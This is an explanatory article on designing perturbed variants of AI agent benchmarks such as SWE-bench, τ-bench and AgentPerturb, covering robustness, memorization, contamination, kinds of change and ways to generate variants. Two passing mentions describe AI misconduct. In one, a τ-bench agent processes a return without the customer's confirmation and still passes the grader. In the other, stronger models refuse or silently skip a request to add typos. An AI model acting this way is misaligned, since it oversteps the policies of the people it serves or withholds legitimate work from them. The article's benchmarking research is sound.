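# Building perturbed variants of established agent benchmarks

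## What a perturbed variant of an agent benchmark is

In AI research, an agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools or operating an interface. It may repair a bug in a code repository, rebook a flight or tidy a spreadsheet. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with an automatic check of whether the agent completed each one. A perturbed variant of an agent benchmark keeps the tasks and changes a specified part of what surrounds them, such as the layout of a web page, the names in the repository or the wording of the request. Researchers can then run the same agent on both versions and compare its scores.

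The comparison is useful because a published benchmark stays the same while new models train on the internet that hosts it. A high score may reflect skill at the work or familiarity with the benchmark's files and solutions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

An agent task has five parts. The instruction states the goal. The starting state is everything that exists before the agent's first action, such as files, database records and open windows. The tools or interface determine what the agent can see and do. A step limit ends runs that go on too long. A grader, which is a program or another model, checks whether the agent completed the task.

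A bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, illustrates these parts. It is one of the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled from bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python repositories. Django generates a method that returns the readable label of a database field. Ouwerkerk, in *Cannot override get_FOO_display() in Django 2.2+*, reported that developers could no longer replace this method with their own. A method written to return "something" did so in version 2.1, but in version 2.2 it returned the standard label.

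The agent receives the text of that report and the repository as it stood before the repair. The real repair, in Django's *Fixed #30931 -- Restored ability to override Model.get_FIELD_display()*, makes Django install its generated method only if the class has no method of that name. It also adds a test that defines a custom method and confirms that Django does not overwrite it. The agent never sees this test, which the grader runs after the agent has finished, along with older tests that passed before the repair and must still pass.

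*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this task as a case study for its variants of SWE-bench. The agent acted through shell commands and could take at most 250 actions.

| Part | In the Django task | What a variant may alter |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text of the bug report | Wording, order, incidental detail |
| Starting state | Repository before the repair | Names, file paths, order of definitions, style of the code |
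| Tools or interface | Shell commands | Tool names, parameters, format of responses |
| Step limit | 250 actions | Nothing, if the two scores are to be comparable |
| Grader | One new test and the older tests | Only what must follow from the other changes, such as names or expected values |

The scaffold is not on this list. It is the software around the model that feeds it observations, runs its actions and sets its step limit, and it can change a score greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks in a smaller subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Scores on the original and the variant are therefore comparable only if both are run with the same scaffold.

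The same five benchmarks recur in work on variants. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 software developers screened a larger sample for unclear reports and unfair tests. It became the standard measure for coding agents, but OpenAI has since concluded that it no longer reliably measures frontier ability. The research group Epoch AI marks it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

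*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the usual choice for web tasks. It has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and a script can reset the sites to the same initial state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers desktop work with 369 tasks that run on virtual machines. Each task has a setup file and its own evaluation script.

τ-bench tests customer service in a shop and at an airline, with a language model playing the customer. Its grader, as Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe it, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have left. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard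 (BFCL)*, check calls by comparing their syntactic structure, which lets the benchmark grow to thousands of functions, and they include multi-step tasks in which earlier calls affect later ones.

### What a variant should leave unchanged

The benchmark as published is the canonical version, and an agent's score on it is the clean score. A change preserves semantics if the task still has the same correct outcome. For example, renaming Django's classes consistently leaves a bug where it was, and the same repair still fixes it. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) separates such changes from perturbations designed to degrade performance. Some variants alter the correct outcome, for instance by changing a price in a shop's database, so the grader needs a new answer to check against.

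If the change preserves semantics, a competent agent should score about the same on both versions, though the perturbed one may take more effort. A developer who knows Django well would lose time if somebody renamed everything in it, but she should still find the bug.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify the expectation by dividing the perturbed score by the clean score and capping the result at 1. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified in its canonical form and 35.6% after changes to the wording, names, layout and code. The absolute drop is 11.2 percentage points, the relative drop (the absolute drop divided by the clean score) is about 24%, and the ratio is 0.76. Because of the cap, an agent that scores higher on the variant gets the same 1 as an agent whose score did not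 change.

### Three purposes

Researchers build variants to measure robustness, detect memorization or reduce contamination. Each aim requires a different comparison, although a single paper often presents them together as if one variant served them all.

Robustness is stable performance under the small changes that an agent will meet in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues include reworded requests ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), reordered data fields, renamed parameters and tools that time out. A drop in score under such changes is a finding in itself, because a company whose booking agent fails after a date format changes has a problem, whatever the cause.

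Memorization is success that depends on recalling benchmark material from training rather than working the task out. A lower score on the variant suggests memorization but does not prove it, since the variant may simply be harder. One way to check is to apply the same change to held-out tasks, which are tasks created after the model's release. Chen and colleagues did this with 110 tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This supports their view that the changes do not make tasks harder, but with so few solved tasks it does not settle the question.

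Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, solutions or environments in a model's training data, whether or not the model uses them. Reducing it means producing a score that earlier exposure inflates less, which requires no comparison with the old score. The most direct method is to collect new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does this with an automated pipeline that keeps drawing tasks from GitHub. A variant instead changes the appearance of old tasks but keeps the same underlying bugs. Its generator, the program or model that produces the changes, can make a different version for each round from a new seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Renaming weakens contamination but does not remove it, because a model that remembers how Django's developers solved the label problem can apply the same check in a repository full of unfamiliar names.

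A variant that only rewords the tasks can measure robustness but fail as a test for memorization. When Chen and colleagues rewrote only the bug reports, GPT 5.1 stayed at 44.6% and GPT-5.4-mini at 46.8%, which indicates that neither agent depended on the exact phrasing. If the variant were used to test for memorization, the same result would suggest that the models had not memorized anything.

The models had evidently seen the benchmark. In a separate experiment, human experts gave the models each bug report piece by piece, without access to the repository, and looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model could recall parts of the actual repair or its tests. Rewording the tasks did not reveal this leakage, probably because the agent still worked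 in a repository with its familiar names. When the researchers changed those names, the scores of the same two models fell by 7.4 and 6.4 points. A steady score on reworded tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model has not seen the benchmark.

### From software testing to mathematics problems

The underlying idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without knowing the correct output, which testers often can't know. For example, nobody can easily verify that a program has found the shortest route through a large network. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A. A tester can run the program in both directions, and if the answers differ there is a bug, even though the tester never learns the true distance. Testers now call a rule like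 this equality a metamorphic relation. The method builds these new tests from tests the program has apparently passed, because a pass can still hide an error.

Benchmark designers usually do have the correct answer. What they take from metamorphic testing is the suspicion of a passed test.

Mathematics benchmarks used a similar approach before it became common for agents. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times gave 5,000 questions. New numbers change the answer, but the chain of reasoning stays the same. The researchers tested 25 models and found lower average performance on the new questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new sets. The researchers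 offered contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Later work has weakened this result considerably. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the dependence between versions of the same question. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Some of the apparent failure of reasoning was therefore due to harder arithmetic. In agent benchmarks too, a change can add unnoticed difficulty, and a gap in scores can be partly noise.

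### What agents add

Unlike a word problem, which is a single piece of text, an agent's environment has parts that must agree with one another, so a new class name must also appear in every file that imports the class and every error message that mentions it. The grader must agree with the new names too. In the Django task, the hidden test calls a method named on the pattern get_foo_bar_display, but the transformed repository used a pattern with "render" and "label", so a correct repair under the new names would fail the old test. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoid this by translating names in both directions. The agent reads and writes the new names, its commands run on the original ones, and the tests check the repair in the original repository.

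Graders that read the environment also change what counts as the same result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if both should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever actions the agent takes and however it words its reply. This suits variants, because a changed environment may well force the agent onto a different route. However, the agent's conduct can also get worse without lowering its score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench can violate the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

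A perturbation can also increase the number of steps an agent needs without changing its score. On the Django task, the agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the transformed one, and it submitted the same repair both times. If the limit had been 200 actions instead of 250, the second run would have ended before the agent finished, and the same behaviour would have counted towards the drop in score.

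Long runs also leave more room for chance. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was about 25%, even though the benchmark didn't change between attempts. A researcher who runs each version once will see some tasks flip from success to failure even if the perturbation has no effect.

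## Choosing what to change and what to hold fixed

Before making a change, the designer of a variant has to work out how it would affect the correct outcome, because this determines whether the original grader still works and what a lower score can mean.

*ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for simulating phone apps, includes sample code for a simple calendar task. The agent must book a meeting at 10 a.m. tomorrow with a named contact and email that person. The grader looks up the contact's email address in the simulated address book and works out the date. It then checks that the agent created an event with the right start time and attendee and emailed the right address.

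### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Calendar example | Correct outcome | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The calendar tool has a new name | Same meeting, same email | A translation of new names and formats |
| Data values | The contact has a new address | Email to the new address | A recomputed answer |
| Rules | A new policy bars meetings before 11 a.m. | No meeting at 10 a.m. | A newly written answer |
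| Missing information | The request omits the time | The agent asks, then books | Credit for asking, and someone to reply |
| Faults | The calendar times out once | Same meeting, same email | Tolerance for retries |

**Presentation.** These changes affect only how the task looks to the agent. On τ-bench, for example, Rabanser and colleagues switch times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock and rewrite dates in US style. In the ARE example, changes like these leave the correct meeting the same, but the grader could still reject it because it checks for a tool named add_calendar_event and compares the start time as a string.

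A translation layer like the one in the Django task solves this. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses one to rename actions in two collections of agent tasks while keeping goals and rewards unchanged. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error, so it can't fall back on names it remembers from training. Several experts reviewed the synonyms because a new name can suggest a different action. For example, an agent may reasonably hesitate to "delete" a booking it would have "cancelled".

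Changing a data value, such as the contact's address, doesn't require editing the ARE grader, because it reads the same address book as the agent. A grader with a stored answer would need that answer updated. Generated values can also change the task by accident. If a generated name belongs to two contacts, the agent can no longer tell whom to invite and should ask.

**Rules.** When a policy changes, the correct action usually has to be decided again. Under the 11 a.m. rule, for example, the policy must specify whether the agent should refuse or propose a later time before a grader can check the response. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) deliberately mismatches rules and answers to test whether its quality metrics fall. It evaluates airline tasks under a shop's policy, or swaps the expected behaviour in 20% to 80% of tasks. A designer who changes a rule but keeps the old grader creates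 the same kind of mismatch by accident. The original answers can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026), which extends τ-bench to cover policy updates, cites audits that found expected actions contradicting the benchmark's own policies.

If a variant omits the time from a calendar request, the agent should ask for it. A grader that only inspects the calendar would fail an agent that asks and waits, but pass one that guesses the expected time. The benchmark therefore needs a language model to simulate the user and supply the missing time.

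Some deletions, however, leave a shorter but complete task. Without the sentence about the email, for example, the agent has nothing to ask about. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) filters out such cases by running agents on each candidate several times. If every run fails in the same way, a language model judges whether the agents completed the shortened task. The filter removed 18 of 233 candidates built from one workplace benchmark.

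The same researchers ran each variant with and without a tool for questioning the user, which separates the effect of missing information from the effect of failing to ask for it. Given three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas with full instructions. It solved 47% of the shortened versions when it could not ask questions and 78% when it could, so the ability to ask recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost. Some of the remaining 22 points were presumably lost because the agent asked poor questions or didn't ask at all.

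The size of the drop depends on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had solved at least once in three tries, so a score of 100% on the unmodified tasks is unsurprising. They also chose the mix of variants so that half were ones agents had always failed without the missing detail.

How readily an agent should ask questions depends partly on how often the user wants to be interrupted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to schedule yoga every evening for six days. The full request also tells the agent to ask if there are conflicts. The annotators' guidelines require such a cue because users' preferences differ.

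A tool fault such as a timeout doesn't change the correct outcome, but the agent needs more steps to reach it. Froger and colleagues were able to add random tool failures to existing tasks without writing new answers because their grader checks changes to the environment, not the exact path. The grader also compares the number of state-changing calls the agent made with each tool against the reference answer. A grader of this type should ignore failed calls so that it doesn't penalize a sensible retry, but it should still catch an agent that books the same meeting twice.

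All this assumes that the fault is temporary. *ReliabilityBench* separates recoverable faults, such as a brief timeout, from lasting ones, such as a suspended account. If the calendar stays unavailable, no agent can book the meeting, and the right outcome is for the agent to report the failure honestly. In the benchmark's tests, one simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and used an average of 1.2 extra tool calls per fault, so the step limit has to allow for these extra calls.

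Distinguishing between kinds of change matters because some lower performance more than others. In *StressWeb* (2026), web agents succeeded on average 54.3% of the time in the clean environment, 49.8% with visual noise and 43.0% with pop-ups. They did worst when the site's interaction rules departed from common conventions. An average over all these changes would depend mostly on how many of each kind the designer included.

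### One change or several

If a variant changes only one thing, a researcher can attribute the drop in score to that change. For example, we know that names account for a good part of GPT-5.4-mini's drop on SWE-bench only because Chen and colleagues also tested a variant in which they changed nothing but the names.

A single edit can have several effects. Adding 500 contacts to the address book, for instance, makes the right one harder to find and also fills the agent's context with text. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, classifies each change by its main target and acknowledges that some changes also affect other parts of the task.

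Combining changes brings a task closer to deployment, where an agent may well face an unfamiliar tool and a vague request at once. It also makes a remembered solution less useful, which helps if the aim is to reduce contamination. But if scores drop, a researcher can't tell from the combined version alone which change was responsible. Testing whether one change worsens the effect of another takes four versions of each task: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both.

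Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on five pairs of changes, applied separately and together. At medium strength, average success was 0.621 under the more damaging change in each pair alone and 0.448 under both. At heavy strength, the figures were 0.292 and 0.200. They conclude that combined changes often interact in ways that can't be predicted from single-change scores.

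That conclusion needs a stricter test, because two changes that cause failures independently will also push the combined score below the lower single score. Multiplying the two single scores and dividing by the clean score gives a rough estimate of the combined score under independence. Using the study's averages, the estimate is about 0.56 at medium strength and 0.22 at heavy strength. The actual combined score is clearly lower than the estimate at medium strength, which suggests an interaction, but close to it at heavy strength. Each combination of model, pair and strength had only 16 tasks, so the results for individual pairs are noisy.

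A single scenario can also test too many capabilities at once. Froger and colleagues tried scenarios that artificially combined three or more, found them unnatural and hard to learn anything from, and left them out.

### How strong to make the change

Testing a perturbation at several strengths shows whether an agent fails gradually or all at once, while testing at one strength shows only whether the agent copes with that much disturbance. The designer should set the strengths before running any agent, to avoid the temptation to adjust them until the drop in performance looks interesting.

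Zheng and colleagues use code to check that their edits increase in strength. They score each edit by how much information it degrades, so a readable new tool name counts as light and an opaque internal code as heavier. The program produces variants only if the scores rise from light to medium to heavy. Average success fell from 0.979 on clean tasks to 0.869, 0.724 and 0.491 at the three levels. Success did not fall in this order for some kinds of change, because a blatant failure message can be easier to interpret than a slightly stale result. Work on τ-bench also uses three preset strengths.

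The effect of a weak change can get lost in chance variation. *ARE* raised the rate of tool errors and irrelevant events, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% with medium and 8.1% with high. Noise is unlikely to have helped the agent, so the higher score at the low level was probably due to chance. A researcher who tested only that level would have seen no harm from noise.

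A very strong change may make a task impossible. Zheng and colleagues checked for this in variants that remove evidence from a tool's reply. A human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the light variants examined, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. The researchers take this to show that the models did not fail because the answers were unrecoverable. That is fair for the light variants, since the models together solved only 48% of them. The models solved just one of the 48 heavy variants, but the annotator also failed on 13 of the 20 examined, so a low score at that level mostly reflects the missing evidence.

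A stronger level of perturbation may also introduce different kinds of edits. The light level in ReliabilityBench uses synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints, and the medium level adds distractions, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. If scores fall between the two levels, the new kinds of edits may be responsible rather than the larger number of edits. Repeating one kind of edit makes the levels easier to compare. Pu and colleagues, for example, removed one piece of information and then two, and Opus 4.5's score fell from 60.5% to 38.7%.

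Repeating a change does not always matter. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which perturbs long conversations with scientific agents, one kind of change caused a degradation of 87.7% when made once and 90.1% when made three times. Timing mattered for other changes. One caused a degradation of about 3.4% early in the conversation and 9.6% late, perhaps because the agent had less opportunity to recover.

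### AgentPerturb: four targets and three types of edit

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic attempt to map these choices. It changes one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. It applies three types of edit to each. A "missing" edit removes needed information, a "redundant" edit adds irrelevant material, and an "incorrect" edit introduces an error. This gives 12 combinations, and each variant contains only one.

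The pipeline starts with a selector, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reads the clean task and picks a suitable target and type of edit. A model then writes the edit, guided by worked examples, and software applies it to a copy of the task. For variants with missing information, the researchers extend the evaluation so that the agent can ask questions and a simulated user can answer them. All other variants keep the benchmark's original grader.

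Finally, a language model that took no part in writing the edit checks that only the chosen target differs, the goal and expected answer are the same, at least one route to success remains, and the task still runs. If any check fails, the pipeline discards the edit and generates another.

The researchers took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long workflows across software applications. They tested ten models with the same scaffold, running each task once in its clean form and once in each of the 12 perturbed forms. Every model scored lower on the variants of both benchmarks.

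| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

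The average relative drop was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, although the absolute drop was larger on APEX-Agents. Clean scores predicted the losses poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score under perturbation and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest relative loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also selected the edits, so its small loss on APEX-Agents might raise suspicion, but its loss on Toolathlon was close to average.

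Changing the written procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while changing the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, removing information from the request did far more harm than any other combination of target and change. These comparisons use only the five models with complete results for every combination.

Xu and colleagues also argue that where an edit is made matters more than its type. If that is right, two edits to the same target should tend to hurt the same tasks. The average correlation between two edits was 0.45 when they shared a target, 0.37 when they shared a type and 0.39 when they shared neither. The difference between 0.45 and 0.37 has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15, so the effect is slight at best.

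More surprisingly, falsifying a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a real one by 5.3. The researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that a call to a misdescribed tool still goes through, so no error alerts the agent, whereas a missing tool is hard to overlook. In one variant, a file reader was wrongly described as able to open only certain file types, and an agent that believes this may never try to open the file it needs.

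However, this result comes from a single model and only 19 variants with false descriptions, 23 with fake tools and 19 with removed tools. The percentages correspond to a net loss of four successes in the first group and one in each of the others.

The overall drops also don't measure robustness alone. The verifier ensures that the expected answer stays the same and remains reachable, but not that everything the agent reads keeps its meaning. Of the three types of edit, only adding redundant material leaves all the original information in place. The other two remove information or make it incorrect, which can mislead the agent, so part of the drop comes from lost information.

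The share of the damage that lost information explains probably differs between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, redundant material did the most damage, which lost information can't explain. On Toolathlon, where missing details in the request dominate, lost information may explain a good deal. Unlike Pu and colleagues, the study did not run the variants both with and without the chance to ask, so it can't separate the two effects.

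Some failures do look like poor robustness even though the edit removed information. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition would create. The answer is the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 for the buyer and 4.5 for the purchase, multiplied by earnings of $466 million. The edit deleted the buyer's multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could access. The agent didn't look for the number or ask for it. It multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and reported the purchase price, $2,097 million, when the correct answer was $5,871.6 million.

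This lack of suspicion was common. The researchers read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after solving the clean task. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that somebody had altered its input. Since they examined only failures, we can't tell whether the agent showed more doubt when it succeeded.

Perturbations can also increase token use, which success rates don't measure. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on a perturbed task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on a clean one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

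All of these figures come from a small sample. With 25 tasks and one clean run of each, a single task is worth four points of the clean score. GLM-5.2 solved four Toolathlon tasks, for a clean score of 16.0, and its relative drop of 55.6% was the largest in the study. If it had solved three, the same perturbed score would have meant a drop of about 41%. The Toolathlon tasks were also not chosen at random. The researchers used the 25 of its 79 tasks for which they could finish the clean run and all 12 variants within their computing budget, and these may well be the shorter or easier ones.

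## Generating variants by template, by program and by language model

After deciding what to change, a designer has to generate the variant tasks, possibly thousands of them, each with a correct grader. The four common methods are templates, program transformations, translating wrappers and rewriting by a language model.

Many projects mix these methods. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns 199 tool-calling tasks into 3,522 variants of 22 kinds. Five kinds, such as paraphrased requests, come from a language model. Eleven, such as adding a second tool with the same name, come mostly from fixed rules. For the other six, software intercepts the agent's first tool call during the run and returns an error.

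### Templates with slots

Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic also work for agent tasks. A solver, which is a small program, works out the correct outcome for whatever values fill the slots. Take the task "Pay Ana $40" in a payment app:

1. Replace the values with slots, which gives "Pay {recipient} ${amount}".
2. Draw a value for each slot from a list or range, using a seed.
3. Prepare a matching starting state, with the recipient among the contacts and money in the account.
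4. Let the solver compute the correct outcome from the same values. Here the balance falls by the amount and one payment to the recipient appears.
5. Discard values that make the task impossible, ambiguous or already complete, such as a payment larger than the balance.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of generating variants by template. It builds phone tasks from 116 templates across 20 Android apps. One template asks the agent to create a calendar event with a given date, hour, title, description and duration, and the grader checks the phone's data for an event with those values. Every run starts on the same emulated phone at 15:34 on 15 October 2023, so time-dependent behaviour doesn't vary. Generating random values was the easy part, and most of the effort went into writing graders that stay valid for any values the generator might draw.

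An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three seeds. With only 116 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Rawles and colleagues therefore ran the agent repeatedly on some of the tasks, with fixed values and with new ones, using 20 trials per task. Success rates differed significantly on two tasks, adding an expense and editing a note. Some tasks looked impossible for the agent with one set of values, but it solved them fairly often with others, so a benchmark that never changes its values can make an agent look incapable by chance.

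Templates can also produce far more variants than anyone could inspect. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark with 387 templates in 15 purpose-built phone apps. Filling the templates' slots gives more than 4,300 tasks. Each task can appear with about ten sets of stored data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens, giving over 3.2 million valid configurations. Before any agent runs, programs check that the names in a task match the stored records, that the task is possible and that it isn't already complete. The researchers reviewed ten other benchmarks, including AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and found none that automatically checks every configuration in this way.

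They also showed why fixed starting states are a weakness. They recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without any input from the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. The few DigiWorld tasks the script completed were simple navigation tasks in which the right button never moves.

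The result on OSWorld follows from probability. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that k recorded runs include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Replaying a recorded success always works in a fully deterministic environment, so an agent that solves a task 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of producing a usable recording within five runs.

Templates usually go wrong in the grader. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests a phone agent on AndroidWorld, reports that the benchmark's strict checks occasionally reject an agent for taking a valid alternative route, and that some tasks fail because of how the generator filled them in. Variants made from a template also differ less than the number of configurations suggests. A million payments to different people still need the same few steps, so an agent that has learned the procedure can solve them all.

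### Program transformations on a syntax tree

A program can rewrite code reliably if it works on the code's syntax tree, a structured representation in which every function, name and statement is a separate node. The tree distinguishes a variable called "total" from the word "total" in an error message, so the program can rename the variable without changing the message, whereas plain search-and-replace would change both.

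Suppose the original code is a function that adds up prices, `def total(prices): return sum(prices)`.

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree.
2. Find the nodes that may change. The names "total" and "prices" may, but "sum" belongs to Python and has to stay.
3. Apply the change, with a seed choosing the new names or positions. The function might become `def river(stones): return sum(stones)`. The program could also insert a loop that never runs, such as one that starts with `while len(stones) < 0`.
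4. Turn the tree back into text and update every file that uses the old names.
5. Run the tests or a reference solution to confirm that the code still behaves as before.

The last step is necessary because some names don't exist until the code runs. For instance, Django builds the names of its label methods from pieces of text, so a tool that renames only the names it finds in the tree would miss them.

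### Wrappers that translate in both directions

A wrapper, like the translation layer in the Django task, leaves the environment alone and changes what passes between it and the agent. In the calendar task from the previous section, it could rename a tool as follows:

1. Pair each old name with one unused new name, so that every translation is reversible. Here, add_calendar_event becomes create_appointment.
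2. Translate everything the agent receives, including tool descriptions, results and error messages.
3. Translate the agent's calls back. When it calls create_appointment, the environment runs add_calendar_event.
4. Let the original grader inspect the original environment.

The new names need not mean anything. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* tests agents with meaningless symbols as well as synonyms.

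*EnvHarness* (2026) generalizes the design by giving every benchmark, and every changed version of it, the same programming interface. The software that runs the agent therefore needs no adjustment, and researchers can stack several changes. The interface also separates resetting the environment from observing it, so a wrapper can reset a task, alter the starting state and then take a fresh observation for the agent without a second reset.

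A wrapper can translate too little or too much. An old name may remain visible in a place the wrapper doesn't cover, such as a screenshot. A crude wrapper may also alter ordinary text, so that an email in which the agent writes about an "appointment" reaches its recipient with a different word. Chen and colleagues reduce this second risk by translating back only the names that the wrapper has substituted during that run.

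### Rewriting by a language model, with a second check

A language model can make changes that are hard to express as rules, such as rewriting a request in the voice of an impatient customer. It can also change the task by accident, so its output needs a separate check. For example, a model rewording "Move my dentist appointment to Friday and let Sam know" might leave out the instruction to tell Sam.

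1. Give the model the task and state what it may change and what must stay the same.
2. The model writes a candidate, for example "Can you shift the dentist to Friday?"
3. A second model, a program or a person compares the candidate with the original. This one no longer mentions Sam, so it fails.
4. Send it back with the reason, and discard the task if it still fails after a set number of attempts. A second try might give "Can you shift the dentist to Friday? Sam needs to know too."
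5. Save the accepted text, because the same model may write something different next time.

Rabanser and colleagues follow the last step, generating paraphrases with GPT-4o once per benchmark and storing them. However, their automatic filter only cleans up formatting and removes paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so it would catch an empty reply but not a paraphrase that leaves out Sam.

Some pipelines check variants more strictly. Chen and colleagues use a second model to restore details missing from rewritten bug reports, then have an engineer review the result. Xu and colleagues combine a verifier model's verdict with automatic tests where the benchmark provides them. The tests help because two language models may overlook the same mistake.

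Sometimes the model doesn't make the requested change. When Zhou and colleagues wanted realistic typing errors in user requests, stronger models tended to silently correct the text or refuse to add mistakes. The researchers therefore used the older GPT-4o-mini for the typos and GPT-5-mini for their other rewrites.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost | Variety | Reproducibility | Typical failure |
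|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and solver | High for each task, then almost nothing per variant | New values, same procedure | Exact, from the seed | Grader rejects a valid route, or the values make the task impossible |
| Program transformation | High for each programming language, then low | Many forms of the same code, within a fixed set of edits | Exact, from the seed | Tool misses names that the code builds as it runs, or adds unnatural clutter |
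| Translating wrapper | Moderate for each interface | Mostly names and formats | Exact, from the saved list of names | Old names leak, or ordinary text changes |
| Language model and check | Low at first, then a fee for every variant and check | Widest | Only from saved output | Model drops a detail, adds one, or skips the change |

The choice of method depends partly on the variant's purpose. Changing values with a template makes a remembered answer wrong, which helps reduce contamination. A syntax-tree tool or a wrapper keeps the underlying solution the same, so it's easier to attribute a drop in score to the altered surface form. Paraphrases from a language model come closest to what real users write, so they suit tests of robustness.

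### Evolve-CTF: 24 versions of each puzzle

The largest test of program transformations on agents uses security puzzles. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player studies a program with a deliberate weakness to recover a secret piece of text, the flag. For *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a puzzle's Python code without changing its behaviour, so the strategy that solves the original also solves every new version.

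The researchers began with 38 puzzles from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. They kept only those that strong models could already solve reliably, since making an unsolved puzzle harder would reveal little. They also dropped puzzles whose code the tool couldn't parse and puzzles without a working reference solution that a program could run, which left 16.

Each puzzle has 24 versions, including the original. The tool can insert redundant loops, conditional statements, functions or comments, a combination of all four, or nothing. Each of these six options comes with or without first renaming the original variables, functions and classes, and with or without then passing the result through an outside program, PyObfuscator. The combination divides a limited number of insertions among the four kinds, so the code is about as long as code with just one kind. PyObfuscator changes the code much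 more than the other steps do. It renames everything, encrypts text and compresses the code.

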